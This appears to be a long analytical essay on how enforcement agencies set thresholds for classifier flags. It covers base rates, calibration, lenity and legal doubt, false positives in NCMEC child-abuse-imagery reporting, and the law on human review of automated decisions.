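DeKay (1996) explains in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% threshold for conviction does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose 1,000 defendants are each 92% likely to be guilty. A court using this threshold would convict them all, including about 80 innocent people, and would acquit nobody who was guilty. If each were 90% likely to be guilty, the court would acquit them all, including about 900 guilty people. An agency therefore can't promise a particular ratio of errors just by choosing a threshold.

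The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary.

| Action | Cost of wrongly acting : wrongly not acting | Threshold | Reason for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a parcel that may contain a flick knife | 1 : 19 | 5% | An officer can reseal the parcel in minutes |
| Billing an importer for extra duty | 1 : 1 | 50% | Either error leaves the same sum with the wrong party |
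| Keeping a knife overnight | 1 : 3 | 25% | The owner can have it back the next day |
| Seizing a shipment of fresh food | 3 : 1 | 75% | The food spoils before anyone can correct the error |
| Charging the owner with an offence | 10 : 1 | 91% | Blackstone's ratio, applied to a charge |

The legal standards for each step still apply, however much harm an error would do. English prosecutors can charge at a threshold below 91% partly because a court must still be sure of guilt before it convicts. Most fixed penalties never reach a court, which weakens that safeguard, so there is a good argument for giving them the same threshold as convictions.

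Choosing the ratio is a value judgement. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the same point about decision thresholds in general. If the agency keeps the software's default setting, the supplier has made that judgement for it. The agency should write down the ratio it wants for each action, with reasons, before anyone tunes the model.

Standards of proof vary less in practice than the formula might suggest. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that the International Criminal Court applies the same standard to war crimes as a local court does to petty theft. Wrongly convicting someone of murder is much worse than wrongly convicting someone of theft, but wrongly acquitting a murderer is also much worse than wrongly acquitting a thief. If both harms increase in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same.

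### One unlawful item in ten thousand

Suppose an agency screens one million items, of which 100 are unlawful. Its classifier flags 95% of the unlawful items and 0.1% of the lawful ones. Officials then put every flagged item through a separate check, which confirms 95% of the unlawful items it receives and 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful | Lawful | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
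| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | About 90 | About 10 | 90% |

Here, a flagged item is about 91% likely to be lawful, even though the classifier flags only 0.1% of lawful items. An official who knew only the 0.1% figure might conclude that a flagged item is 99.9% likely to be unlawful. This mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that a lawful item is flagged with the chance that a flagged item is lawful.

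Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows how good a classifier has to be to avoid this problem. The likelihood ratio is the recall divided by the share of lawful items that the classifier flags, here 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. It connects the odds before and after a flag:

odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

The odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 950 gives odds of about 0.095 to 1, or a probability of 9%. To reach Blackstone's 91%, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. With the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 lawful items.

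The second check has a likelihood ratio of 95, and multiplying the two ratios gives 90,250. This raises the probability to 90%, just short of Blackstone's threshold.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Prosecutors in Los Angeles assumed independence without evidence in 1964, when they accused Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery because the couple matched a description of the robbers. A mathematician multiplied the estimated frequencies of six features, including a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and calculated that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because features such as beards and moustaches tend to occur together.

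Two classifiers trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes. If both mistake a particular comb for a flick knife, the second check will confirm the error. If the second check wrongly confirms 30% of the lawful items that reach it, about 300 of them will remain alongside the 90 unlawful ones, and precision will be 23%. A human reviewer who has already seen the model's answer may not be independent either, as a later section on human review explains.

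Precision is also an average. The 100 confirmed items might include 60 certain to be unlawful and 40 that are each only 75% likely to be. An agency that looked only at the average of 90% would charge nobody under Blackstone's ratio, but would charge everyone if the average rose slightly. The formula applies to each item separately, so it would allow a charge for the 60, provided the other elements of the offence were equally certain.

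### What a score of 0.9 means

The formula needs a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the items that score 0.9 truly fall within the category. A calibrated model can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are unlawful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, and because the odds started at 1 to 1, the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. Among the million items above, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The same likelihood ratio raises them to only 9 to 9,999, so an item that scores 0.9 is less than 0.1% likely to be unlawful.

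Engineers can recalibrate the scores to fit the new base rate, which gives officials accurate probabilities. However, Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged, so the model becomes no better at separating unlawful items from lawful ones. Pollanen studies predictions of violent crime by people awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants are rearrested for violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its warnings to be right half the time. Published studies suggest that existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6.

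Another method is to try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that this worked better than taking the threshold from the formula. When a false positive was counted as more than 30 times as harmful as a miss, the best threshold was 1, which made the classifier useless for telling vandalism from ordinary edits. An agency that gets this result should conclude that its classifier isn't good enough for that action.

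All these methods treat the reference labels as correct. If the labellers wrongly thought that small lock knives were exempt from section 139, a model could be perfectly calibrated to their labels and still be wrong in law.

Correct labels can also go out of date. In 2022, the US firearms agency ATF issued a rule on kits for assembling guns at home. The rule cancelled the agency's earlier decisions that particular unfinished parts and kits were not frames or receivers, the main components that US law treats as firearms, but kept most decisions that a part was a frame or receiver. The Supreme Court upheld the rule's definitions in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A classifier trained on the old decisions would clear some kits that now count as firearms, even though its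 calibration on the old test set would be unchanged.

Philosophers call a related worry the reference class problem. Any individual case belongs to many groups, and each group gives a different probability. Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427 grams of heroin. At sentencing, an expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers to calculate a 99% chance that Shonubi's earlier trips had brought in more than two kilograms in total. But Shonubi was also a toll collector, and data on toll collectors would have given a quite different estimate.

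The mathematician James Franklin proposes using the group defined by every statistically relevant feature. Other scholars reply that the problem affects all evidence, since even a witness belongs to several groups with different records of accuracy. Franklin's answer works well when the data contain the right features. For pocketknives, the courts made the lock the decisive feature, but it would look statistically irrelevant in data labeled by people who ignored it.

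### From the category to the offence

Even a perfectly calibrated probability that a knife falls within section 139 covers only one element of the offence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how threatening the words were (cited in Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, 2025). A classifier could assign a probability of 100% that a post is threatening without any evidence of what its author understood.

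Combining the elements leads to what lawyers call the conjunction paradox. Suppose a civil claim has two independent parts, each 70% likely to be true. Each part passes a 50% threshold, but the chance that both are true is 49%. Common law courts still seem to accept that a claimant who proves each part has proved the whole claim.

Legal theorists have offered several solutions. Edward Cheng suggests comparing the whole claim with each rival account separately. The claim's 49% is then higher than the 21% chance that only the first part is true, the 21% chance that only the second is, and the 9% chance that neither is. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one of these rivals to be true, and their chances add up to 51%. Other scholars, including some who reject the use of probability in trials, think courts should assess the whole account at once in light of all the evidence.

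When an agency is deciding whether to charge someone, *p* in the formula has to be the probability of guilt, so assessing the whole account is the safer policy. A system that applied a 91% threshold to each of three independent elements could recommend a charge when the probability that all three hold was only 75%.

### Statistical evidence as proof

Suppose the agency improves its second check until 95 of every 100 confirmed items are unlawful, then charges all 100 owners without examining the items further. Many people would object, even though the figure exceeds Blackstone's threshold. Philosophers have discussed similar cases for decades. In one, only 499 of the 1,000 people watching a rodeo have paid. Each spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis. In another, 99 of the 100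 prisoners in a yard help kill a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict on that evidence alone.

Some scholars think the intuition against relying on statistical evidence is a bias. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and courts might make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based on little more than a DNA match found by searching a database, which is largely statistical evidence.

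Most philosophers have tried to justify the intuition instead. David Kaye and Dale Nance argue that a court should be suspicious when there is less evidence than a proper investigation would produce. This reply is less convincing for the prisoners, since by assumption no further evidence exists, but it applies well to parcels because an officer can open the box. A prosecutor who offers only a score has to explain why nobody did. Christian Dahlman argues that verdicts based on statistics alone don't encourage people to obey the law, because the rodeo spectators face the same penalty whether or not they paid.

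A classifier's score differs from the rodeo statistic if the score depends on the item itself. If the owner had bought a lawful knife, the photograph would have been different and the score would probably have been lower, whereas the evidence against a rodeo spectator is the same whatever that person did. The classifier loses this advantage if it also uses the sender's country or the owner's age.

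*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) explains the problem with such features through *United States v. Vue*, in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after a package of drugs arrived at their address. According to law enforcement data, people of Hmong ancestry were involved in 95% of smuggling cases in the city but made up 6% of its population. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, adding the brothers' ancestry would seem to raise the figure to 93%.

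Di Bello and colleagues reject this calculation because the 95% describes smuggling in general. Smuggling operations differ in place and method, so nobody knows how likely the culprits in this crime were to be Hmong. They compare the statistic to an eyewitness whose distance from the scene and eyesight are unknown. A prosecutor can look for evidence about the package instead of guessing, which answers a possible objection that someone forced to guess would still do better using the general figure.

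They also suggest that general patterns cause less difficulty when the question is general, such as whether a defendant might reoffend before trial. By the same logic, an agency might use the sender's history to decide which parcels to open, subject to discrimination law, but it should leave that history out of any score that goes into a prosecution file.

### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the law

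A classifier gives two parcels the same score of 0.6. The X-ray of one is blurred, and the object inside could be a flick knife or a torch. The X-ray of the other clearly shows a tuna knife with a 21-inch blade, and the only doubt is whether it legally counts as a sword. An officer can find out what is in the first parcel by opening it, but someone with legal authority has to decide whether "sword" includes a tuna knife.

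The errors also accumulate differently. If an agency seizes 1,000 parcels with blurred images, each with a 60% chance of containing a flick knife, it will be wrong about 400 times. But if it seizes 1,000 identical tuna knives, either all the seizures will be right or all will be wrong, because the same legal ruling applies to every knife.

Criminal courts deal with factual doubt through the standard of proof. American courts deal with doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute through the rule of lenity, which resolves a tie between two plausible readings in the defendant's favour. Many other legal systems have a similar principle of strict construction. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court and is quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to interpret ambiguity in favour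 of the accused. Schabas writes in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute* that the provision "has been rarely cited and even more rarely applied".

Harawa's *Reviving lenity* traces the American rule of lenity to *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). The defendant was accused of a killing on an American ship in a Chinese river, but the statute covered killings on the "high seas". Chief Justice Marshall saw some force in the government's argument for including rivers, but held that only Congress could extend the crime. Harawa gives two justifications for the rule: legislators, not judges, should define crimes, and people need fair notice of what is forbidden. The rule also places the risk of unclear drafting on the government, which can rewrite the law.

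Lenity can matter outside criminal trials. In *United States v. Thompson Center Arms Company* (1992), a tax case, the Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer "made" a regulated firearm by packaging a pistol with a kit that could turn it into either a regulated weapon or an unregulated rifle. The Court found the statute ambiguous and resolved the ambiguity in the company's favor because the same words could also support a criminal charge. A customs agency that uses one definition for both billing and prosecution therefore can't assume that courts will accept a broader reading for billing.

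Judges disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule of lenity. Some American decisions require only reasonable doubt about a statute's reach after the usual methods of interpretation, while others require a "grievous ambiguity". Justice Gorsuch favours the lower threshold. Justice Kavanaugh, in an opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that lenity should have a very limited role, and that requiring proof of a guilty mind can protect people who lacked fair notice. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* describes a recent 5–4 decision on a sentencing law as a move towards Gorsuch's position. But Gorsuch also wrote the majority opinion in *VanDerStok*, which refused to apply lenity to gun kits because the text was clear enough. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought any ambiguity should count against the government. English courts resolved the doubt about lock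 knives against their owners.

Lenity is therefore an unreliable guide to how a court will rule, and nobody can turn it into a threshold. A score of 0.6 for the tuna knife is either a prediction of which reading people prefer or a result of disagreement among the model's labellers. Raising the threshold to 0.91 would spare the owner for now, but a retrained model might score the same knife at 0.95 even though the law had not changed. Owners can read a statute and the rulings on it but not a threshold inside a model, so letting the score settle open legal questions would deprive them of fair notice.

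A better design reports doubt about the facts separately from doubt about the law's meaning. For the tuna knife, the system could report 99% confidence in the blade's length and shape, and add that the knife's legality depends on which meaning of "sword" applies. The agency can then apply its threshold to the facts alone. It should charge the owner only if the offence covers the knife on every reading a court might reasonably adopt, or if a court has already adopted a reading that covers it. If the agency thinks the broader reading is correct, it can bring one test case and leave the other 999 owners alone until the ruling.

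### The case for flagging more

High thresholds also harm people. In the example of one million items, the classifier misses five of the 100 unlawful items, and the second check wrongly clears about five more. Someone may be stabbed if the missed items are flick knives, and a child may still be living with their abuser if they are images of child abuse. Blackstone's ratio also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Larry Laudan as a dissenter from the common view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

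An agency can accept Blackstone's ratio for convictions and still want a filter that flags too much, as long as someone corrects its errors later. Suppose it lowers the classifier's threshold, so that recall rises to 99% and the share of lawful items flagged rises to 1%. The classifier now flags 99 unlawful items and about 10,000 lawful ones. After the second check, about 94 unlawful and 100 lawful items remain flagged. The lower threshold catches four more unlawful items, but it requires 9,000 more reviews and leaves 90 more lawful items flagged after both checks.

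Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens next. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a missed unlawful item 100 and a wrongful charge 1,000, which preserves Blackstone's ratio. Suppose also that every confirmed item leads to a charge. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of lawful items, flagging a lawful item costs 1 + (0.01 × 1,000) = 11 on average. If they confirm 95% of unlawful items, flagging an unlawful item avoids 95 units of harm for 1 unit of work, a net benefit of 94. The filter's threshold should then be

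11 / (11 + 94) ≈ 10%

If the reviewers defer to the model and wrongly confirm half of the lawful items, flagging a lawful item costs 501, and the threshold rises to

501 / (501 + 94) ≈ 84%

The right filter setting depends heavily on the reviewers' error rate. An agency has to measure that rate at the workload the filter will create, because reviewers with nine times as many items have far less time for each.

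The calculation also assumes that one organisation bears all the consequences of errors. An online platform that reports suspected abuse images to the authorities may face penalties for missing one, while police do most of the work of sorting out its mistaken reports. A false positive does the platform almost no harm, so the formula gives a threshold close to zero.

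## What over-reporting does to police: child abuse imagery

American companies that discover suspected child abuse imagery must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US charity that passes reports to police around the world. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, 77% of them about users outside the United States. Police investigations in other countries therefore often begin with a flag from an American company's software.

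### One report from upload to investigation

Messaging services that scan for child abuse imagery can detect known images by computing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each picture sent and comparing it with the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only identical copies, while a perceptual hash also matches cropped or resized ones, because similar pictures get similar hashes. The company has to choose how similar the hashes must be to count as a match. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which evaluates scanning by messaging and email providers, cites an estimate that the most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, makes at most one false match in 50 billion.

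A match relies entirely on the legal judgement of whoever reviewed the original picture. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies.

A new picture has no known copy to match, so a classifier has to estimate whether it shows abuse, and mistakes are more common. Google told the Commission that its reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024, or 0.5%. At Yubo, a social app, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged by tools that look for new imagery and for grooming, an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes.

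The Commission also repeats a claim that equates 99% precision with a 0.1% false positive rate for a classifier from Thorn, a charity that makes detection software. But Microsoft identified abuse imagery in only about 0.00027% of the items it processed. At that base rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent items would raise roughly 370 false alarms for every real image.

After the flag, the report passes through several hands.

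| Stage | Who may look at the file | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A moderator, or nobody | Whether to report it |
| NCMEC | An analyst, if the software does not recognise the file | What it shows, how urgent it is and which country should get it |
| National police | An officer | Whether it is criminal there, and whether there is a lead |
| Local police and prosecutor | An investigator | Whether the evidence supports a case against a particular person |

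In Germany, the report goes to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). According to a BKA graphic, staff first check whether the content is criminal under German law. They then look for a starting point for an investigation and work out which local force is responsible.

American police may also need a warrant to open a reported file that no moderator has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported from hash matches alone, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the ruling applies, a company that skips human review saves staff time, but police must then get a warrant before they can find out that a picture is harmless.

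### Why companies report too much

US law requires companies to report abuse imagery once they know of it, but not to search for it. Since 2024, a large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. There is no comparable fine for reporting an innocent picture. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* adds that missing abuse imagery can also damage a company's reputation, and notes that researchers at Stanford had predicted over-reporting for these reasons.

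NCMEC has weaker tools against poor reports. It notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance and publishes company names. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC listed twelve companies whose reports had this problem more than half the time, including Zoom, Grindr, X.AI and Amazon AI Services. It has since seen significant improvement from the last three.

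A report with no location still reaches US federal police, but NCMEC can't send it to a local force, and it has to be sorted like any other report. In 2025, NCMEC alerted police to over 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in immediate danger. That is about one report in 400, and NCMEC has to find them among everything else companies send.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000. The headline described AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

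Bloomberg found in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon's software had been comparing pictures from the public web with a database of known abuse imagery before the company used them to train its AI models. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a version of that story, quotes a spokesperson who said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives.

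Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, at first took this to mean that Amazon had found 380,000 copies of known abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* called on the charity to correct the public's impression. Pfefferkorn added an update once it became clear why the threshold mattered, but even then only suggested that many of the reports were wrong.

Amazon's staff later reviewed the year's reports. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon gives these results:

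| Training data reports, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as abuse imagery | 4,376 |
| Retracted as false positives | 1,093,671 |

The precision was 0.4%. Amazon (2026) confirmed the figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley and said it had added filters that substantially reduce the false positive rate. The company had scanned billions of items. If the total was ten billion, which is only a guess, the software wrongly flagged about one in 9,000, so a test on a few thousand ordinary pictures might not have revealed the problem.

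The threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a model, while keeping one abuse image is a serious failure. But Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report, where a false positive does much more harm. Amazon handles this better in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, where human reviewers verify positive matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025.

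These reports probably led to few, if any, investigations of innocent people. They came from web pages, not customer accounts, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they contained neither the picture nor its hash. The head of the tipline told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with them. The reports mainly distorted public statistics. A press release for a Senate bill cited the supposed surge in AI-generated material. NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026, after Amazon had sent it an average of 3,000 reports a day for a year.

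### The "Generative AI" box

The misunderstanding began with a box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. According to the technical instructions, ticking it means the file is believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn writes that companies also ticked it for written requests for abuse imagery, for attempts to upload a known image as part of a prompt, and for known images in training data. Companies could explain which they meant in a free text field, but did not have to.

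NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* later divided the 1.5 million AI-related reports of 2025 by what they concerned.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Training data at other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | Over 30,000 |
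| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a written prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

The full-year figures include about 182,000 reports of users who possessed AI-generated child abuse imagery, made it or tried to make it. Techdirt therefore overcorrected when it concluded, after the Bloomberg story, that the real volume of such material was very small. It based that conclusion on the tipline head's remark that companies other than Amazon sent "really, really small volumes".

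Companies also fail to label many of the AI images they report. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The label matters to police because an image of a real child may lead them to a victim in danger, while searching for a child who does not exist wastes their time.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is rebuilding the form over several years to allow more detail, but that the quality of reports will still be limited by what companies choose to enter.

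### What "not criminal" counts

National police forces publish figures that seem to show how often the reports are wrong. According to a press release from Germany's interior ministry, federal police office and child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, and the other 48% were not. A parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2025) puts the relevant reports for 2023 at 89,336, about half of that year's total.

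The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns on privacy, obtained older figures from the Irish police. Of 4,192 reports in 2020, police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of scanning, says the Swiss federal police estimate that 80% of reports are not criminally relevant.

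None of these figures measures a classifier's error rate. The Irish ones come closest because they have a separate category for false positives. The remaining 80% of the Irish reports should not all be counted as mistakes, because they include 2,869 that police counted neither in the 20% nor as false positives. The German figure measures whether the reported content is criminal in Germany, so it combines wrong matches with pictures that the software identified correctly but that German law permits. Breyer quotes the Swiss estimate without giving any reasons for it.

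The companies' own error rates, by contrast, can be too low. Meta gave the Commission a rate of 0.12% for 2024, but it counted only items that it restored after a user appealed. If a user gave up or never understood what had happened, Meta's decision counted as correct. The true rate could be much higher, and a figure for all companies combined, such as Germany's, can't show how much higher.

A correct report can also be useless to police if they cannot identify a suspect. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that the office forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times as a result of the 205,000 reports. One case can combine several reports, so this does not mean police dropped the other 90,000 relevant ones. Münch also said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect, and he expected 95% if internet companies had to keep records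 of their customers' IP addresses for three months. He was arguing for that law, so his forecast deserves some caution, but better image recognition would not fix the failure to identify suspects.

The volume itself causes delays. The BKA received nearly four times as many reports in 2024 as in 2020, and heise online describes its officials as overwhelmed. *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* (Patzig, 2026), a news report on the BKA's latest figures, again describes investigators as reaching their limits. Sweden ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with reports it had not prioritised, some from 2018. If any of those reports concerned a child who was still being abused, help came up to five years late.

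In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of cases police opened fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. Weak reports taking up officers' time could explain this, but so could a change in priorities or more duplicate reports.

### One picture under several laws

Part of the German 48% may come from differences between legal definitions, which vary in at least four ways.

Age is the simplest difference between countries' laws. US federal law treats everyone under 18 as a minor. German law has one offence for imagery of children under 14 and another, with lower penalties, for imagery of those aged 14 to 17. The second offence exempts some pictures that teenagers make with each other's consent and keep for their own use. A 17-year-old's picture on a partner's phone can therefore be lawful in Germany but a serious crime in the United States.

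Countries also differ in how they treat drawings. A 2009 Act banned possession of some drawn images in England, whereas Japan left manga out when it banned possession of abuse imagery in 2014. In Germany, distributing a drawing can be an offence, but the ban on possession covers only depictions of real or realistic events.

Whether a synthetic image is illegal depends on similar wording. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on computer-made images that involve no real child. Congress then passed a narrower law on images that are indistinguishable from real ones. Image generators have since made such images much more common, and people can still dispute whether a stylised picture is "realistic" or "indistinguishable".

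Context is the hardest thing for software to judge. A parent may photograph a rash for a doctor, and an appalled stranger may forward a video to warn others. NCMEC has a category for exploitative pictures of identified victims that may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, such as non-pornographic pictures that circulate alongside it. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not involve crimes under Swedish law.

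A company that trains one global classifier has to choose one set of labels. If the labels follow the widest legal definition, police in countries with narrower laws receive reports they can't use. If they follow the narrowest, the classifier misses images that are illegal elsewhere. The penalties give companies a strong reason to choose the widest.

The alternative is to have the model describe the picture and leave the legal conclusion to a separate rule for each country, much like the question trees for German hate speech. The model would estimate an age range and state whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. NCMEC's analysts already label files by type of content and estimated age. Even then, nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old in a photograph. And 14% of the 2025 reports had no known country of origin, so it would be unclear which country's rule to apply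 to them.

### A father in San Francisco

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the parents took them on the father's phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after taking the pictures, the father learned that Google had disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022 and identified him only as Mark.

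A classifier had flagged the pictures, which were new and so could not match any hash. Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen any rash or redness. They had also found an older video in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, that they considered suspicious. Mark thought the video probably showed an intimate family moment he had filmed one morning.

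Google reported Mark, and San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator tried to reach him but couldn't, because Google had cut off his email and phone service. Police concluded that no crime had occurred and closed the case. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore his account, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs.

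This case would not count as an error in most company statistics. The reviewers confirmed the classifier's flag and the appeal failed, so the false positive appears only in the police file.

Since then, companies that scan messages in Europe have had to publish more about complaints. Google told the Commission that it restored 10 accounts in 2023 after 297 European users appealed against suspensions, and 19 in 2024 after 216 appeals. The EU's current rules also call for complaint procedures, but only for messaging and webmail, so a parent whose phone copies a medical photograph to cloud storage would have to rely on other law.

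### European law on voluntary scanning

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging companies from inspecting what their users send. A temporary exemption introduced in 2021 lets them scan voluntarily for abuse imagery and grooming. It expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states could not agree on an extension. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restored it in July. Under its introductory text, companies should use the least intrusive technology available, produce as few false positives as possible, and report their error rates every year.

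The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. It still does not cover apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules and plan to meet on 8 December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, describes their positions based on a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches to be approved in advance and limited to known images and specific users, which would largely confine companies to matching. The governments' position would also permit classifiers. These make more mistakes than matching, but they are the only way to find a picture that nobody has reported before.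 Such a picture is also more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

### Children and offenders found through reports

The reports do help police find children and offenders. One indication is NCMEC's 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. More than 800 reports that year concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million NCMEC reports in 2025 for 24 European countries. Its director called them crucial to investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*, published just before the exemption expired.

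Figures that connect reports to results are rare. Between 2022 and 2024, Sweden received about 63,000 NCMEC reports and counted 232 convictions from such reports. Austria identified 25 children from some 44,000 reports over the same three years. These results are small relative to the number of reports, but many reports concern old images of victims whom police elsewhere have already identified. Cases also take years, so most convictions from the 2024 reports are still to come.

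The Commission's table of identified children has a much larger total, 22,473 for 2024, but Germany accounts for 86% of it. The German figure covers all recorded victims, including those whose abuse had nothing to do with the internet. The Commission acknowledges that it can't calculate how many children the reports helped to identify, but infers that the number is significant. It finds "no indications" that the exemption is disproportionate, but also says the data are insufficient for a definitive answer. Several countries sent partial figures or none, so the lack of such indications is weak evidence that the exemption is proportionate.

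The lapse between April and July 2026 offered a chance to see what voluntary scanning contributes. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the BKA was still receiving over 10,000 reports a month and concluded that the lapse had changed nothing. But the average in 2024 was about 17,000 a month, so reports may have fallen considerably. The lapse also did not affect scanning of public posts, and only 36% of the EU's reports in 2024 came from chat, messaging or email services. Comparing how many children police identified before and during the lapse would be more useful, but Germany's victim statistics do not record what started each investigation.

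## Making human review more than a formality

When software wrongly flagged a father's medical photographs of his son, Google employees looked at the pictures and upheld the flag. Lawmakers treat human review as a main protection against a classifier's errors. Review works only if reviewers reject the classifier's wrong answers, and an agency can't assume they do just because a person looks at every case.

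### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards.

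Police and prosecutors dealing with crime come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Again, a law can authorise an exception, but the person must at least have the right to human intervention. An agency that wanted a camera to issue fines by itself would therefore need legislation that allowed it. Both laws protect only people, so a company whose goods a model has reclassified can't rely on either.

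Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European privacy regulators said in guidance adopted in 2018 that a token human step does not exempt a decision, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could reason the same way about a classifier whose flags officials almost always follow, even if an official signs every decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

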